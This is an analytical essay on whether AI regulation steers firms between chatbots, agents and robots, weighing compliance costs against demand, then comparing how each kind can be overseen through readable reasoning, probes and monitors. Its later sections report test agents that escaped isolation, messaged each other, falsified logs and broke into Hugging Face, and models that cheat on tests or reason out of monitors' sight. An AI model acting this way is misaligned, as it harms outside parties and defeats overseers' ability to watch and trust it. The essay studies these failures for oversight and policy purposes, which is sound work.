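The table offers little support for the idea that regulation pushes companies toward robots, since that switch would take a company from the lightest regime to the heaviest. There is somewhat better support for a push toward agents, because a company can launch an agent as quickly as a chatbot and few duties target an agent's actions. But switching would save a company money only if some of the duties on its chatbot didn't apply to its agent.

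### A customer-service chatbot that starts paying refunds

Suppose an online shop that sells in Europe and California has a chatbot that explains its refund policy, but an employee still has to issue each refund. The shop then connects the chatbot's model to its payment system so that the chatbot can check orders and issue refunds itself. Some of the duties below belong to the shop and others to its software supplier.

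| Duty or cost | Chatbot | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tell EU customers that it is an AI system | Yes | Yes, if customers talk to it |
| Mark generated text in the EU | Yes | Yes |
| California's companion-chatbot safeguards | Exempt | Exempt |
| Make good on wrong statements to customers | Yes | Yes |
| Bear the loss from mistaken or fraudulent refunds | Rarely | Yes |
| Protect access to the payment system | No | Yes |
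| Let customers contest automated decisions under the GDPR | No | Only if a decision affects them significantly |
| EU high-risk duties | No | No, unless it also judges something like creditworthiness |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | The model's developer only | The model's developer only |

Every duty that applied to the chatbot also applies to the agent, along with two or three more. The shop saves money on the text rules only if it removes the conversation. If customers instead fill in a form and the agent pays or refuses without writing anything, the duties to identify the system and mark its text, which were the cheapest on the list, largely disappear.

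Existing law can make a company liable for what its chatbot says. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim the airline's discount for bereaved relatives after travelling. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees.

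The same kind of error costs more when an agent makes it, because the customer gets the money without having to go to a tribunal. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the system wrongly decides in one conversation in a thousand that a customer should get $80, and that one customer in ten insists when staff refuse to honour a chatbot's promise. The errors would then cost the shop 0.8 cents per conversation with a chatbot and 8 cents with an agent. Fraud would raise the agent's figure once people learned which stories get it to pay.

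The shop could avoid some of this by having an employee approve each refund, but this provides oversight only if the employee checks them. An employee who clicks "approve" several hundred times a day provides the kind of human veneer that Yew and colleagues describe, and they note that people tend to rely too much on AI advice. European data protection authorities have said that a token human role does not take a decision outside the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result. Refunds of $80 would rarely be significant enough to trigger those rules, so the law leaves the shop to decide how closely to check small payments.

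### China's content rules and its robots

China comes closest to the conditions for the feared tilt. Text services offered to the public must be tested and registered before launch. The Interim Measures do not apply to companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a model that schedules a factory's repairs does not have to be tested on its political answers. Meanwhile, Stanford HAI reports that China's latest five-year plan makes embodied AI a national priority, with state funding and shared data infrastructure. In November 2025 the government's main planning agency warned of a possible bubble in humanoid robots, which more than 150 companies were making.

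The evidence that censorship drove investors from chatbots to robots is thin. The content rules did not stop companies from launching chatbots, and by March 2025 the authorities had registered 346 generative AI services. Support for robots also predates the rules. In January 2023, three months before the first draft of the Interim Measures, the industry ministry and other departments published a "Robot+" plan to double the density of robots in manufacturing from its 2020 level by 2025. China's enormous manufacturing sector also provides customers for robots and suppliers of their parts. Subsidies and factories could explain the robot boom even without chatbot regulation. But the state's later emphasis on embodied AI did follow the content rules, so the dates alone don't show whether the rules contributed.

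The one suggestion that Chinese regulation redirected technology companies concerns the enforcement campaign against internet platforms, rather than the content rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a 2022 article by the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who argued that China used this campaign to push big companies toward core technologies, including AI and driverless cars. The campaign was far harsher than the content rules. In 2021, regulators fined the e-commerce company Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for violating competition law. Zhang's argument supports the idea that a state can move investment by punishing one line of business and praising another. But it concerns a push from shopping, payments and other platform businesses toward AI in general, and does not show investment moving from language models to robots.

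The exemption in the Interim Measures depends on who uses a system, so it would favour business software rather than robots. A talking robot sold to families could come under the content rules as a chatbot would, and so could an agent that writes messages for the public. The cheapest way to avoid the rules is to sell the same language model to businesses for their internal work. If the rules redirected investment, the first sign would be a shift from consumer chatbots to business software after mid-2023, strongest among companies that had planned public services. Someone with records of Chinese venture funding could check this by comparing those companies with others that had always sold to businesses.

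## How large compliance costs are beside demand and computing costs

A company that sells an agent instead of a chatbot avoids, at most, some notices, marks and tests. Whether avoiding them is worth a change of plan depends on how their cost compares with salaries, computing bills and sales. Arguments about compliance costs under the EU AI Act rely mostly on two figures, up to 17% of a system's development cost and up to €400,000 per system. Yew and colleagues cite both, and Marino and Lane's *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* repeated them in January 2026. Both figures come from a single study of an early draft of the Act, and they apply to fewer companies than people who quote them usually imply.

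### Where 17% and €400,000 come from

The think tank CEPS and two consultancies carried out the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* in late 2020. The study estimated the cost of meeting five requirements for a hypothetical average AI system worth €170,000: training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness. Staff would spend about 343 hours a year on these, which comes to €10,977 at €32 an hour. A fifth of an employee's time (€12,800), security tests (€5,000) and extra data (€500) raised the total to €29,277, or 17.22% of the system's value. Human oversight made up €7,764 of that total, mostly for a tenth of a data scientist's time.

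The 17% applies to a company that did none of the compliance work before. When the researchers allowed for existing practice, the share fell to 11%. Both figures apply only to high-risk systems, which the researchers assumed to be 10% of the market. But most experts at their workshop thought the rate of €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists. Doubling it would raise the compliance cost to about €53,000, or 31% of the €170,000 cost of building the system, although higher salaries would raise the building cost too.

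*How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021) put the Act's cost to the European economy at €31 billion over five years. The study's higher projection for 2021 to 2025 would produce a similar total, €31.3 billion, if every AI system in the EU paid the full 17%. The total would fall to €2.4 billion if only a tenth of systems paid and existing practice counted. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) objected that not every system would pay and that existing practice should count, and called the larger figure grossly exaggerated.

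The €400,000 is mainly the cost of a quality management system, the documented procedures a company uses to check its own work. The estimate draws on interviews with an expert in health software at Philips, who described a 100-person company launching one medical device. Setting up the system and getting the first product approved costs €193,000 to €330,050, and upkeep costs €71,400 a year. The study itself gives €401,450, the sum of the higher setup figure and a year's upkeep, as the upper end for the first year, although CEPS complained that Mueller had probably just added those figures.

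Much of that cost does not recur. A second product adds only €13,000 to €37,500 for its own documents and review. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff argued that counting the cost of a quality system would be "misleading" because most AI makers already have one. For a company that has one, the one-off costs fall to between €117,750 and €174,800. The Act as adopted also lets most developers in its eight high-risk fields check their own compliance, which could remove outside auditors' fees of €77,000 to €114,000 from the first-year total.

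Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, calculated that compliance would cut the profits of a company with €10 million in sales and a 10% margin by 40%. That figure applies to the first year of compliance for a company that has no measures in place. In the second year, upkeep would take about 7% of profits.

Later estimates are higher. An opinion piece, The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, estimates that a 50-worker firm would initially pay €320,000 to €600,000, whereas the study's formula gives €216,000 to €319,000. These are all forecasts, since the high-risk duties do not begin until December 2027.

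### California and the frontier developers

*How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reviews the official estimates for draft rules under California's privacy law. The state's economists expected a company to spend 120 hours on its first risk assessment, at an average of $56.40 an hour, or $6,768. A company that uses automated systems for significant decisions, such as hiring or lending, would also need 240 to 360 hours of programming to notify people and let them opt out, at a cost of $21,874 to $32,810. Later years would cost 15–30% as much as the first.

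Rinehart thinks these figures are too low. Small firms often hire outside consultants, and at $148 an hour the risk assessment would cost $17,760. Rinehart also asked three chatbots to play a compliance officer, and two of them estimated 400 to 580 hours for the first assessment. The chatbot estimates are weak evidence, but the complaint about hourly rates is reasonable. California adopted a narrower version of the rules in September 2025.

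The US Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule for developers of the largest models in 2024 but never put it into force. It estimated that the rule would require 5,000 hours of work a year across up to 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. Even at the $100.61 an hour that California's economists assumed for lawyers, each company would pay about $33,500 a year. Trade groups called the estimate far too low, and the head of one payments company suggested $570,000 to $815,500 a year.

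The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimates the cost of complying with the European Parliament's draft rules for general-purpose models, the strictest version then under negotiation. The estimate includes five extra employees working on tests for three months or more, plus outside evaluators, documentation and a quality system. Compliance would cost about €824,000 for a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, or 1.34% of the estimated cost of building it. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, which takes longer to test, compliance would cost about €1.4 million, or 0.07% of the estimated cost of building it.

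The Future Society, which was arguing for stricter rules, puts compliance costs for GPT-4 at about €1 million, or 0.22% of a €457 million investment. Its percentages are low partly because it counts the full price of the chips, which a developer can reuse. Sam Altman has said that training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, and compliance costs would be about 1% of that figure.

### Two budgets

Suppose a leading laboratory spends €10 billion a year, a deliberately low round figure, and releases four models at the 10²⁶ level. At €1.4 million each, compliance costs €5.7 million. Other countries' rules, lawyers and incident reports would add to this, so the table also shows ten times that amount.

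The smaller firm has 40 employees and spends €5 million a year (also invented). It sells one high-risk product in the EU and has no quality system. The Commission's study treats some costs as fixed and others as proportional to staff numbers:

first-year cost = fixed cost + variable cost × (staff ÷ 100)

The lower estimate is about €206,000 (€167,100 + €97,300 × 0.4), and the upper estimate is about €302,000 (€235,625 + €165,825 × 0.4). The five requirements add €29,277, with some overlap in the paperwork.

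| Developer | Yearly spending | Compliance cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory, four models | €10 billion | €5.7 million | 0.06% |
| Leading laboratory, ten times that cost | €10 billion | €57 million | 0.6% |
| 40-person firm, first year | €5 million | €235,000–€331,000 | 4.7–6.6% |
| 40-person firm, later years | €5 million | About €101,000 | 2% |

If the small firm spent only €3 million, its first-year share would be 8–11%. For comparison, *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) cites an estimate that the average American firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on regulatory tasks.

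A 40-person company outside the high-risk fields would pay almost none of these compliance costs. The Act therefore gives small firms a reason to stay out of hiring, credit and the other listed fields, and some companies told the Commission's researchers that they might. But the high-risk duties are the same for chatbots and agents, so this incentive affects what a firm uses AI for and has little effect on which kind it builds.

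### Why waiting costs more than paperwork

The Commission's researchers acknowledged that they had not estimated the cost of delayed market entry. For the 40-person firm, a six-month delay would cost €2.5 million in salaries and rent, roughly eight to eleven times the cost of the first-year paperwork. For a laboratory whose product earns €1 billion a year, a three-month delay postpones €250 million in sales, compared with €1.4 million for the documents and tests. The laboratory will lose some of those sales to competitors.

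Delays of this length are plausible. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, estimates that a company needs 6 to 12 months to put one technical standard into practice. Europe's standards bodies were planning about 35 standards for the AI Act, though no company would need all of them, and companies could work on several at once.

A ban costs a company all the profit from a product, however efficient its compliance department is. Liability is harder to plan for because nobody knows how large it will be. If a developer faces a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a €5 billion judgment, the expected annual cost is €5 million. If the chance is one in fifty, it is €100 million. Courts have not yet decided enough chatbot or agent cases for an insurer to tell which probability is closer to the truth.

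Paperwork becomes expensive when every unit has to pass a check. O'Keefe and Frazier cite estimates that nuclear safety requirements account for 23% of the cost of a nuclear plant's concrete and 41% of the cost of its steel. A software developer tests each version of a model once and then copies it for free. A robot maker also certifies a design once, but it has to build each machine to match that design and repeat some of the certification when the design changes.

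### Why companies drop AI systems or hold them back

If legal costs often decided which AI systems companies build, they should show up among the reasons for abandoning projects. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) examines two sets of cases. The first, from a public database of AI incidents, contains 91 systems that organisations dropped, most of them after release. Legal or regulatory concerns played a part in about 40% of the 91. The second, from a survey of people who work on AI, contains 12 abandoned projects and 5 that continued although the respondent thought they should have stopped.

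| Reason (cases can have several) | Public database, 91 cases | Survey, 17 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
| Legal or regulatory concerns | 37 | 1 |
| Problems in development, such as poor data or performance | 23 | 14 |
| Lack of money, staff or computing power | 4 | 9 |

The database collects controversies, so it over-represents systems that attracted regulators and journalists. The survey better reflects ordinary business decisions but covers only 17 cases. Neither includes projects that nobody proposed because the law looked discouraging. Still, the survey suggests that projects usually end because they don't work or cost too much to run. Developers may cite running costs even after public criticism. When Stanford took down Alpaca, a language model that critics had accused of spreading misinformation, the university's spokesperson mentioned only the cost of maintaining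 it.

Large companies have also kept finished products out of the EU. Google launched its chatbot Bard in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but didn't launch it in the EU until July, after questions from the Irish data protection regulator. Apple, citing the EU's competition rules for large platforms, kept its AI features off European iPhones until April 2025, about five months after their American launch. In September 2024, Meta released the Llama 3.2 models that can interpret images under a licence that excluded developers based in the EU. OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent outside the EU in July 2025 and made it available there later that summer.

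In each case the company still built the product and changed only when or where it was available. The delayed products included a chatbot, a phone assistant and an agent, so the delays gave no clear advantage to agents. The data protection and competition rules that Google and Apple faced apply to all of these products.

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) explain in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* that multinationals rarely abandon Europe because the market is large and many customers will keep buying even if compliance makes a product somewhat worse or more expensive. Companies then choose, as American software makers did under the encryption rules, between one compliant version for everyone and a separate one for Europe. A separate version is most expensive if the rule affects an early design decision. A rule requiring an on-screen notice is unlikely to affect research because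 the notice is easy to add in one country, but a rule on how developers train models is much more likely to.

Small developers are more likely to leave. O'Keefe and Frazier cite a working paper that found the GDPR drove about a third of available apps from Google's app store.

### The case that demand explains the rise of agents and robots

Customers compare an agent's price with the cost of paying someone to do the work, so developers can charge much more for an agent than for a chat subscription. In February 2026 Anthropic announced that annualized revenue from Claude Code, its programming agent, was more than $2.5 billion, less than nine months after general release. The EU's labelling duties had not yet begun and California's law on companion chatbots was six weeks old, so those rules can hardly have caused growth that mostly came before them. If rules on text cost a chatbot developer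 $20 million a year (an invented figure), that would be 0.8% of Claude Code's $2.5 billion.

There was also a technical reason. Training by trial and reward works best where a computer can check the result, as it can by running tests on a program. Developers could therefore improve agents quickly at programming, which was also work that companies paid well for.

Investment in driverless cars and robots is even harder to attribute to lighter regulation. Driverless cars face the slowest approvals of any AI product, yet Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, raised $16 billion in February 2026. Skild AI, which develops models to control robots, raised about $1.4 billion that January. Investors evidently thought the potential market justified the delay.

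Compliance costs are even smaller beside computing budgets. At the start of 2026, Amazon planned to spend about $200 billion on capital projects that year, Alphabet $175–185 billion and Meta $115–135 billion, much of it on data centres for AI. The industry group DIGITALEUROPE, which wants the rules relaxed, estimates that the AI Act could cost companies about €3.3 billion a year, according to Digital Watch's *DIGITALEUROPE urges changes to EU AI Act rules for industry*. That is less than 1% of what those three companies alone planned to spend, so a small change in chip prices would affect their plans more than the whole Act.

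### Why small costs could still matter early

Comparing compliance costs with total spending can understate their influence on investors, who care about what is left after spending. Suppose a start-up needs €15 million over three years and has a 10% chance of being worth €200 million at the end. Its expected value is €20 million, so the investor's expected gain is €5 million. Compliance costing €500,000 in total would add only 3% to spending but cut the expected gain by 10%. A six-month delay costing another €2.5 million would reduce the gain to €2 million. The investor would then choose an otherwise identical start-up in another field that had neither cost.

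Investors also consider rules that do not exist yet. A fund that expects juries to punish chatbot companies may avoid them years before any verdict, and that effect would not appear in any compliance budget. When many funds make the same choice early, path dependence can turn a small difference in cost into a lasting lead for one paradigm.

This argument is sound, but it applies to fewer cases than it might seem. Agents already earn billions, so a small cost can no longer decide between them and chatbots. It could still matter for world models and systems that learn only from reward, but their best-known companies have raised about $1 billion each, and €331,000 of paperwork is about 0.04% of that. The most exposed start-ups are small ones without such backing, particularly in health, hiring and companionship, where the rules are strictest. If investors look at delay, the largest cost in the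 example, the rules should push them away from robots and driverless cars.

### If AI does the paperwork

O'Keefe and Frazier, who describe themselves as on opposite sides of the debate over regulating AI, expect the cost of many compliance tasks to fall sharply as AI improves. AI systems could test other systems for weaknesses, watch for incidents, follow changes in the law and write the reports. They could do little to cut the cost of a duty that requires human judgement or a fixed waiting period, such as a six-month wait before a developer releases a model.

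O'Keefe and Frazier propose laws that take effect only once compliance is cheap. Their example is a ban on exporting models that would make it much easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. The ban would start one month after the government found that an automated test could identify such models with error rates of at most 1%, for no more than $10,000 a model, and that every affected company could buy the test on fair terms. Waiting for a cheap test would protect small firms, which may be unable to afford expert testing. But O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that the dangerous models might arrive before the test does, and that regulators may find it hard to measure how much a compliance tool saves.

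Cheap compliance would weaken most of paperwork's steering effects. Large developers would lose part of the advantage that fixed costs give them. If compliance became 90% cheaper, the 40-person firm's first-year compliance cost would drop to about €24,000–€33,000, well under 1% of its spending.

However, laws that wait for automated tests could create a new difference between paradigms. Chatbots are quicker to test than agents, so if each rule took effect when its test became cheap, chatbots would probably be regulated first, which is the imbalance that critics of chatbot rules fear.

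Duties that require a person would have the opposite effect. Suppose an agent handles a purchase for 10 cents of computing, and the law requires an employee who earns $30 an hour to spend two minutes checking it. The check costs $1, ten times as much as the agent's work, and the ratio rises as computing gets cheaper. A chatbot's user does the same checking unpaid. Companies that use agents would have a strong reason to make the check as short as the law allows.

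## Whether agents, robots and systems without readable reasoning are harder to oversee

The value of an employee's two-minute check on an agent's purchase depends on what the agent's record shows and whether the purchase can still be stopped. Oversight has five parts: seeing what a system did, understanding why, judging it in time, stopping it, and undoing the damage. Chat models may be easier to oversee than agents or robots in some of these respects and no easier in others.

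An agent that orders the wrong medicine leaves an exact record of the order, so its mistake is at least as easy to see as a chatbot's wrong advice. But the mistake is harder to catch in time, because the medicine may arrive before anyone reads the record.

Chat models are harder to oversee than this example suggests. In the lawsuits over ChatGPT, the users had read every word, and the plaintiffs argue that those words caused the harm. When a long conversation feeds a user's delusion, the user is often the only person reading it, and the delusion makes it harder for them to judge what they read.

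### What written reasoning adds

Reasoning models often write down the steps that lead to an action, and *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why this text can be informative. Nearly all leading AI models are Transformers, which pass each word through a fixed stack of layers. Information flows only up the stack, so a result from a late layer can reach an early one only if the model writes it down and reads it back. A long calculation in which each step depends on the last therefore has to pass through the text, much as most people need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers. Models usually write out their reasoning on easier tasks too, but they don't have to. People can generally follow the text because models learn from human writing. Models have written phrases as plain as "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test.

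OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measured how much a model's written reasoning helps a monitor, which is another AI model, detect specific behavior. The monitor read records of the model's work and had to detect, for example, whether it had cheated on a programming task or used a planted hint. The score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% of real cases and wrongly accuses 10% of innocent ones scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, while one that flags every case scores zero. In almost all of the 24 test environments, monitors did substantially better when they could read the reasoning than when they saw only actions and final answers.

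Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. A developer can often reach similar ability by running a large model briefly or a smaller one for longer. The smaller one will be easier to monitor, but it uses more inference compute, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". The EU's threshold does not count inference compute, so it happens to favour the smaller model. A developer that used this loophole might end up with a system that is easier to oversee.

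A model's written reasoning is incomplete evidence, however. In one of OpenAI's tests of whether a model was telling users what they wanted to hear, the reasoning revealed very little. Korbak and colleagues add that some dangerous actions need little reasoning, and that a model can write harmless-looking text while doing the rest of its reasoning internally. If developers penalise a model in training for writing down bad intentions, it may also learn to leave them out and act as before.

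### Models that write less

In late 2025 OpenAI found that monitorability had hardly changed over two large reinforcement learning runs, though it warned that larger runs might reduce it. Nine months later it released GPT-6 Astra. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the model shows "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" and can do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its past models, though still legible. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models.

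Press reports suggested that Astra uses a "looped" design, which sends information through the same layers several times before the model writes a word. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), the company says that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that this was unintentional. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports that Tomek Korbak, who now works at OpenAI, attributed the change to greater intelligence, not architecture. If he is right, readable reasoning will shrink as models improve, whatever their design, and a rule against looped designs would at best slow the loss. If the design is responsible, developers could choose a different one.

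There is some evidence that models' need to write out their reasoning is gradually declining. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks without letting them write any reasoning. GPT-5.5 correctly answered about half of the questions that take people about three minutes. The length of question that models can answer at this reliability has doubled roughly every year since 2019. If that pace continued, it would reach an hour in a little over four years.

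A new design could produce a sudden jump instead. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a measure of this risk. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can carry out without passing through a step that people can read. In a simplified example, a model with 60 layers, each counted as one step, can take 60 steps between one written word and the next. If it loops through its layers 20 times before writing, it can take 1,200.

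Developers have a commercial reason to try such designs, because long written reasoning is slow and expensive. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes Coconut, an experimental model that feeds its internal state back into itself instead of writing words. On a logic test, it matched the 98.8% accuracy of a version of GPT-2 that wrote out its reasoning, while using about a tenth as many tokens (the word fragments that models process). On another test, Coconut scored 97% and the GPT-2 version scored 77.5%. GPT-2 is old and small, so the savings may not carry over to larger models. Davies and Bearman know of no leading model that developers have confirmed to reason this way.

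Some unusual designs stay readable. DiffusionGemma, for example, refines a whole passage of text at once instead of writing it word by word. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) argues that the model keeps most of the transparency of ordinary written reasoning, but warns that future models that reason without text may not.

### Overseeing a model that does not write

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, tested what an overseer can still learn when a model's reasoning is not available as text. They gave models questions with a hint, such as a user's remark that the answer was probably 1,020, and trained monitors to detect when the hint had changed the answer. Some models wrote out their reasoning, some answered directly, and others reasoned in numerical internal states instead of text.

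The most consistent monitor was a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity while the model writes its answer. It worked about as well whether or not the model had written out its reasoning. On school mathematics, a monitor that read the written steps could match the probe, because when a model had copied the hint, its steps often did not lead to its answer. On everyday knowledge questions, the written steps helped less, because several arguments can support the same answer. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the type of task and access to the model's internals mattered more than whether the model reasoned in words.

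That is encouraging, but the models had only about a billion parameters, and the researchers had trained them to rely on hints. The researchers also had many labelled examples of the target behaviour. A company worried that its purchasing agent might defraud a supplier has few examples of fraud to train a probe on. Using a probe also requires access to the model's internals, which usually only the developer has. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, judged in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that such methods did not yet offer as much insight as written reasoning.

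### Agents nobody was watching

Readable reasoning helps oversight only if somebody reads it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, and California is suing OpenAI over the incident. OpenAI let METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, investigate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test scored them.

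The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files, along with about 1,300 records of individual agents' reasoning and actions. They could not read it all in their six days on site, so they used about $400,000 worth of computing to have AI agents read the material. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the attackers. They produced over a thousand pages of analysis, but they made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying.

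The written reasoning was more trustworthy than the action log. In about 7% of the records, agents had falsified some of their own logged actions, apparently as small tests. METR saw little interest among the agents in falsifying their reasoning, though it could not rule out subtler tampering. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task or unethical and joined it anyway, while some refused.

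Oversight failed mostly because it came too late. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team noticed agents reaching the internet and using a message board in late May. The agents got into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, but OpenAI's security staff found them only on 19 July, after an alert. OpenAI had monitors that read reasoning but was not running them on this test. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI improved those monitors using what it learned from the incident.

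For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. At their average rate that week, the agents would have exchanged almost 300 messages and files in those 30 minutes. Some damage is also hard to undo. OpenAI could rebuild its own systems, but it could not be sure of recalling private data that agents had copied to a public page.

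An agent that books hotels is much less dangerous than the agents in the test. The test ran without many of the safeguards in OpenAI's products, and a large share of its tasks were impossible, which gave agents a reason to look for ways to cheat. OpenAI found that agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise its infrastructure when it ran them with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. Still, the break-in was not an isolated incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

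### Testing one agent says little about a team

Companies increasingly run agents in teams, which also makes oversight harder. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine that used the same model. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had one target for catching cases and another for cost, and no program could meet both.

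With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the share of cases caught by the teams' programs was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by single agents' programs. With two less capable models, the gap was about 5 points or less. But on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points. A company therefore cannot predict how a team of agents will behave by testing one agent, and a team that does well on one task may do badly on another.

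In the sepsis task, diffusion of responsibility accounted for about 84% of the gap. Agents kept to their own part of the program, tested the whole less often, and tended to ignore problems or leave them to others. Having them review each other's work did not reliably help. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and give the team a written safety specification. These measures cost little, so part of the extra risk comes from how companies organise agents rather than from the agents themselves. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, on tasks designed to force a choice between safety and business goals.

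### Robots can hurt people, but people can see them

Robots are arguably harder to oversee because they move fast and can injure people. A car at 50 km/h travels about 21 metres in the second and a half a remote supervisor might take to notice a problem and press a button. A serious injury, unlike a refund, can't be reversed. Many robots that run on learned models have a slower part that plans in words and a faster part that turns camera images into movements many times a second. A supervisor can read the plan but not the reason for a particular movement.

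Stopping can be dangerous too. In 2023, a Cruise car hit a pedestrian and stopped. It then tried to pull over, as it was programmed to do after a collision, and dragged her underneath it.

On the other hand, engineers have spent decades designing machines whose safety does not depend on a person's quick judgement. A light curtain, for example, is a row of beams that stops a machine when somebody breaks one. Engineers set its distance from the danger by multiplying a person's walking speed, 1.6 metres a second in the usual standard, by the time the machine needs to stop. If a robot arm needs half a second, the curtain has to be at least 0.8 metres away, plus an allowance for a reaching hand. The curtain works whatever the robot's model computes. For software agents, the nearest equivalents are spending limits, restricted permissions and isolation from the internet, and in July the agents got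 past the isolation. Light curtains also suit a fenced factory cell much better than a kitchen or a street, where the robot has to work among people.

Robots are also limited in number and easy to notice. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 540,000 industrial robots installed in factories worldwide in 2024, most of which repeat fixed movements. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for a single round of tests in July 2026. When a robot injures someone, the time and place are usually known and there is often a witness, whereas the agents' attack went on for days before OpenAI connected it to its own test. After the 2023 accident, Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to change the software. But when a fleet shares software, a bad update can reach every car overnight.

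### The five parts compared

In this table, "good" means that a competent overseer can usually manage that part with tools commonly used in late 2026. The last column is about a way of building models rather than a product, since either a chatbot or an agent could lack readable reasoning.

| Part of oversight | Chat model | Agent | Robot | Model without readable reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing | Good for the user, poor for everyone else | Fair: detailed logs, but often too long to read and open to tampering | Good: visible actions and sensor records | Fair: actions visible, reasoning hidden |
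| Understanding | Good if it writes its reasoning, otherwise fair | Fair: readable reasoning, but teams are hard to follow | Poor for single movements, fair for plans | Poor without access to the model's internals |
| Judging in time | Good: the user reads before acting | Poor unless it has to ask first | Poor for a single movement, fair for a fleet | Depends on the product |
| Stopping | Good | Fair: somebody has to notice, then reach every copy | Good in a factory, fair on a road | Depends on the product |
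| Undoing | Fair: easy before the user acts, hard after psychological harm | Fair for payments, poor for leaked data | Poor for injuries | Depends on the product |

The claim that oversight becomes harder is strongest for agents, because they can act before anyone reviews their output. A company that moves from a chatbot to an agent on the same model keeps the readable reasoning but no longer has a person reading every answer before anything happens. It can restore some of that review by making the agent ask before it spends money or deletes files, although these checks take staff time. The claim is weaker for robots, because physical dangers are easier to see and the safety engineering is more mature. Losing readable reasoning would affect every kind of system compared here, because monitors for agents depend on it and robots' plans may too.

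### Are language models the safer route?

Heavy regulatory costs on language models could favour systems that learn mainly from reward. One participant in the 2023 debate over licences for frontier AI feared this outcome and compared it with the loss of nuclear power to environmental campaigning. On this view, language models would have helped guard against reward-trained agents and given researchers something harmless to practise on.

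The comparison works only if a rule stops the safer technology and lets the more dangerous one through. Germany, for example, burned more coal after it began closing reactors in 2011 than it would have if they had kept running. One reply is that the licensing proposal would have applied to reward-trained agents too. That seems right for the part that required approval for training runs above a certain size. It is less clear for the part that relied on a multiple-choice exam, because a system that learned to control machinery by trial and error might never take one.

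*AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, a forum post written soon after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, argues that a model trained only to predict text is relatively safe because it imitates people, has little reason to plan ahead, and works in language that others can read. It argues that light training on human feedback does little to change this, and that the danger begins when developers reward a model for solving hard problems by any means. Such rewards favour planning and strategy and give the model no reason to describe its reasoning honestly.

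One reply defended reinforcement learning. Its writer would prefer a weaker text predictor that has learned to reason in text over an equally capable system built on a stronger predictor that does everything internally. OpenAI's measurements support this, since smaller models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor than larger ones that reasoned briefly. But OpenAI's review of the break-in supports the fear about behaviour raised in the post. A training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack rewarded attempts to search for hidden files and probe the system, and these became more common. The agents learned to cheat even though their reasoning was readable.

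Another reply gave humanity roughly no chance of stopping at pure text prediction, because people want systems that do their work for them. The leading agents now indeed combine a language model with a great deal of reinforcement learning. Rules on chatbots are therefore more likely to push companies towards these mixed systems than towards ones that never learned from human text.

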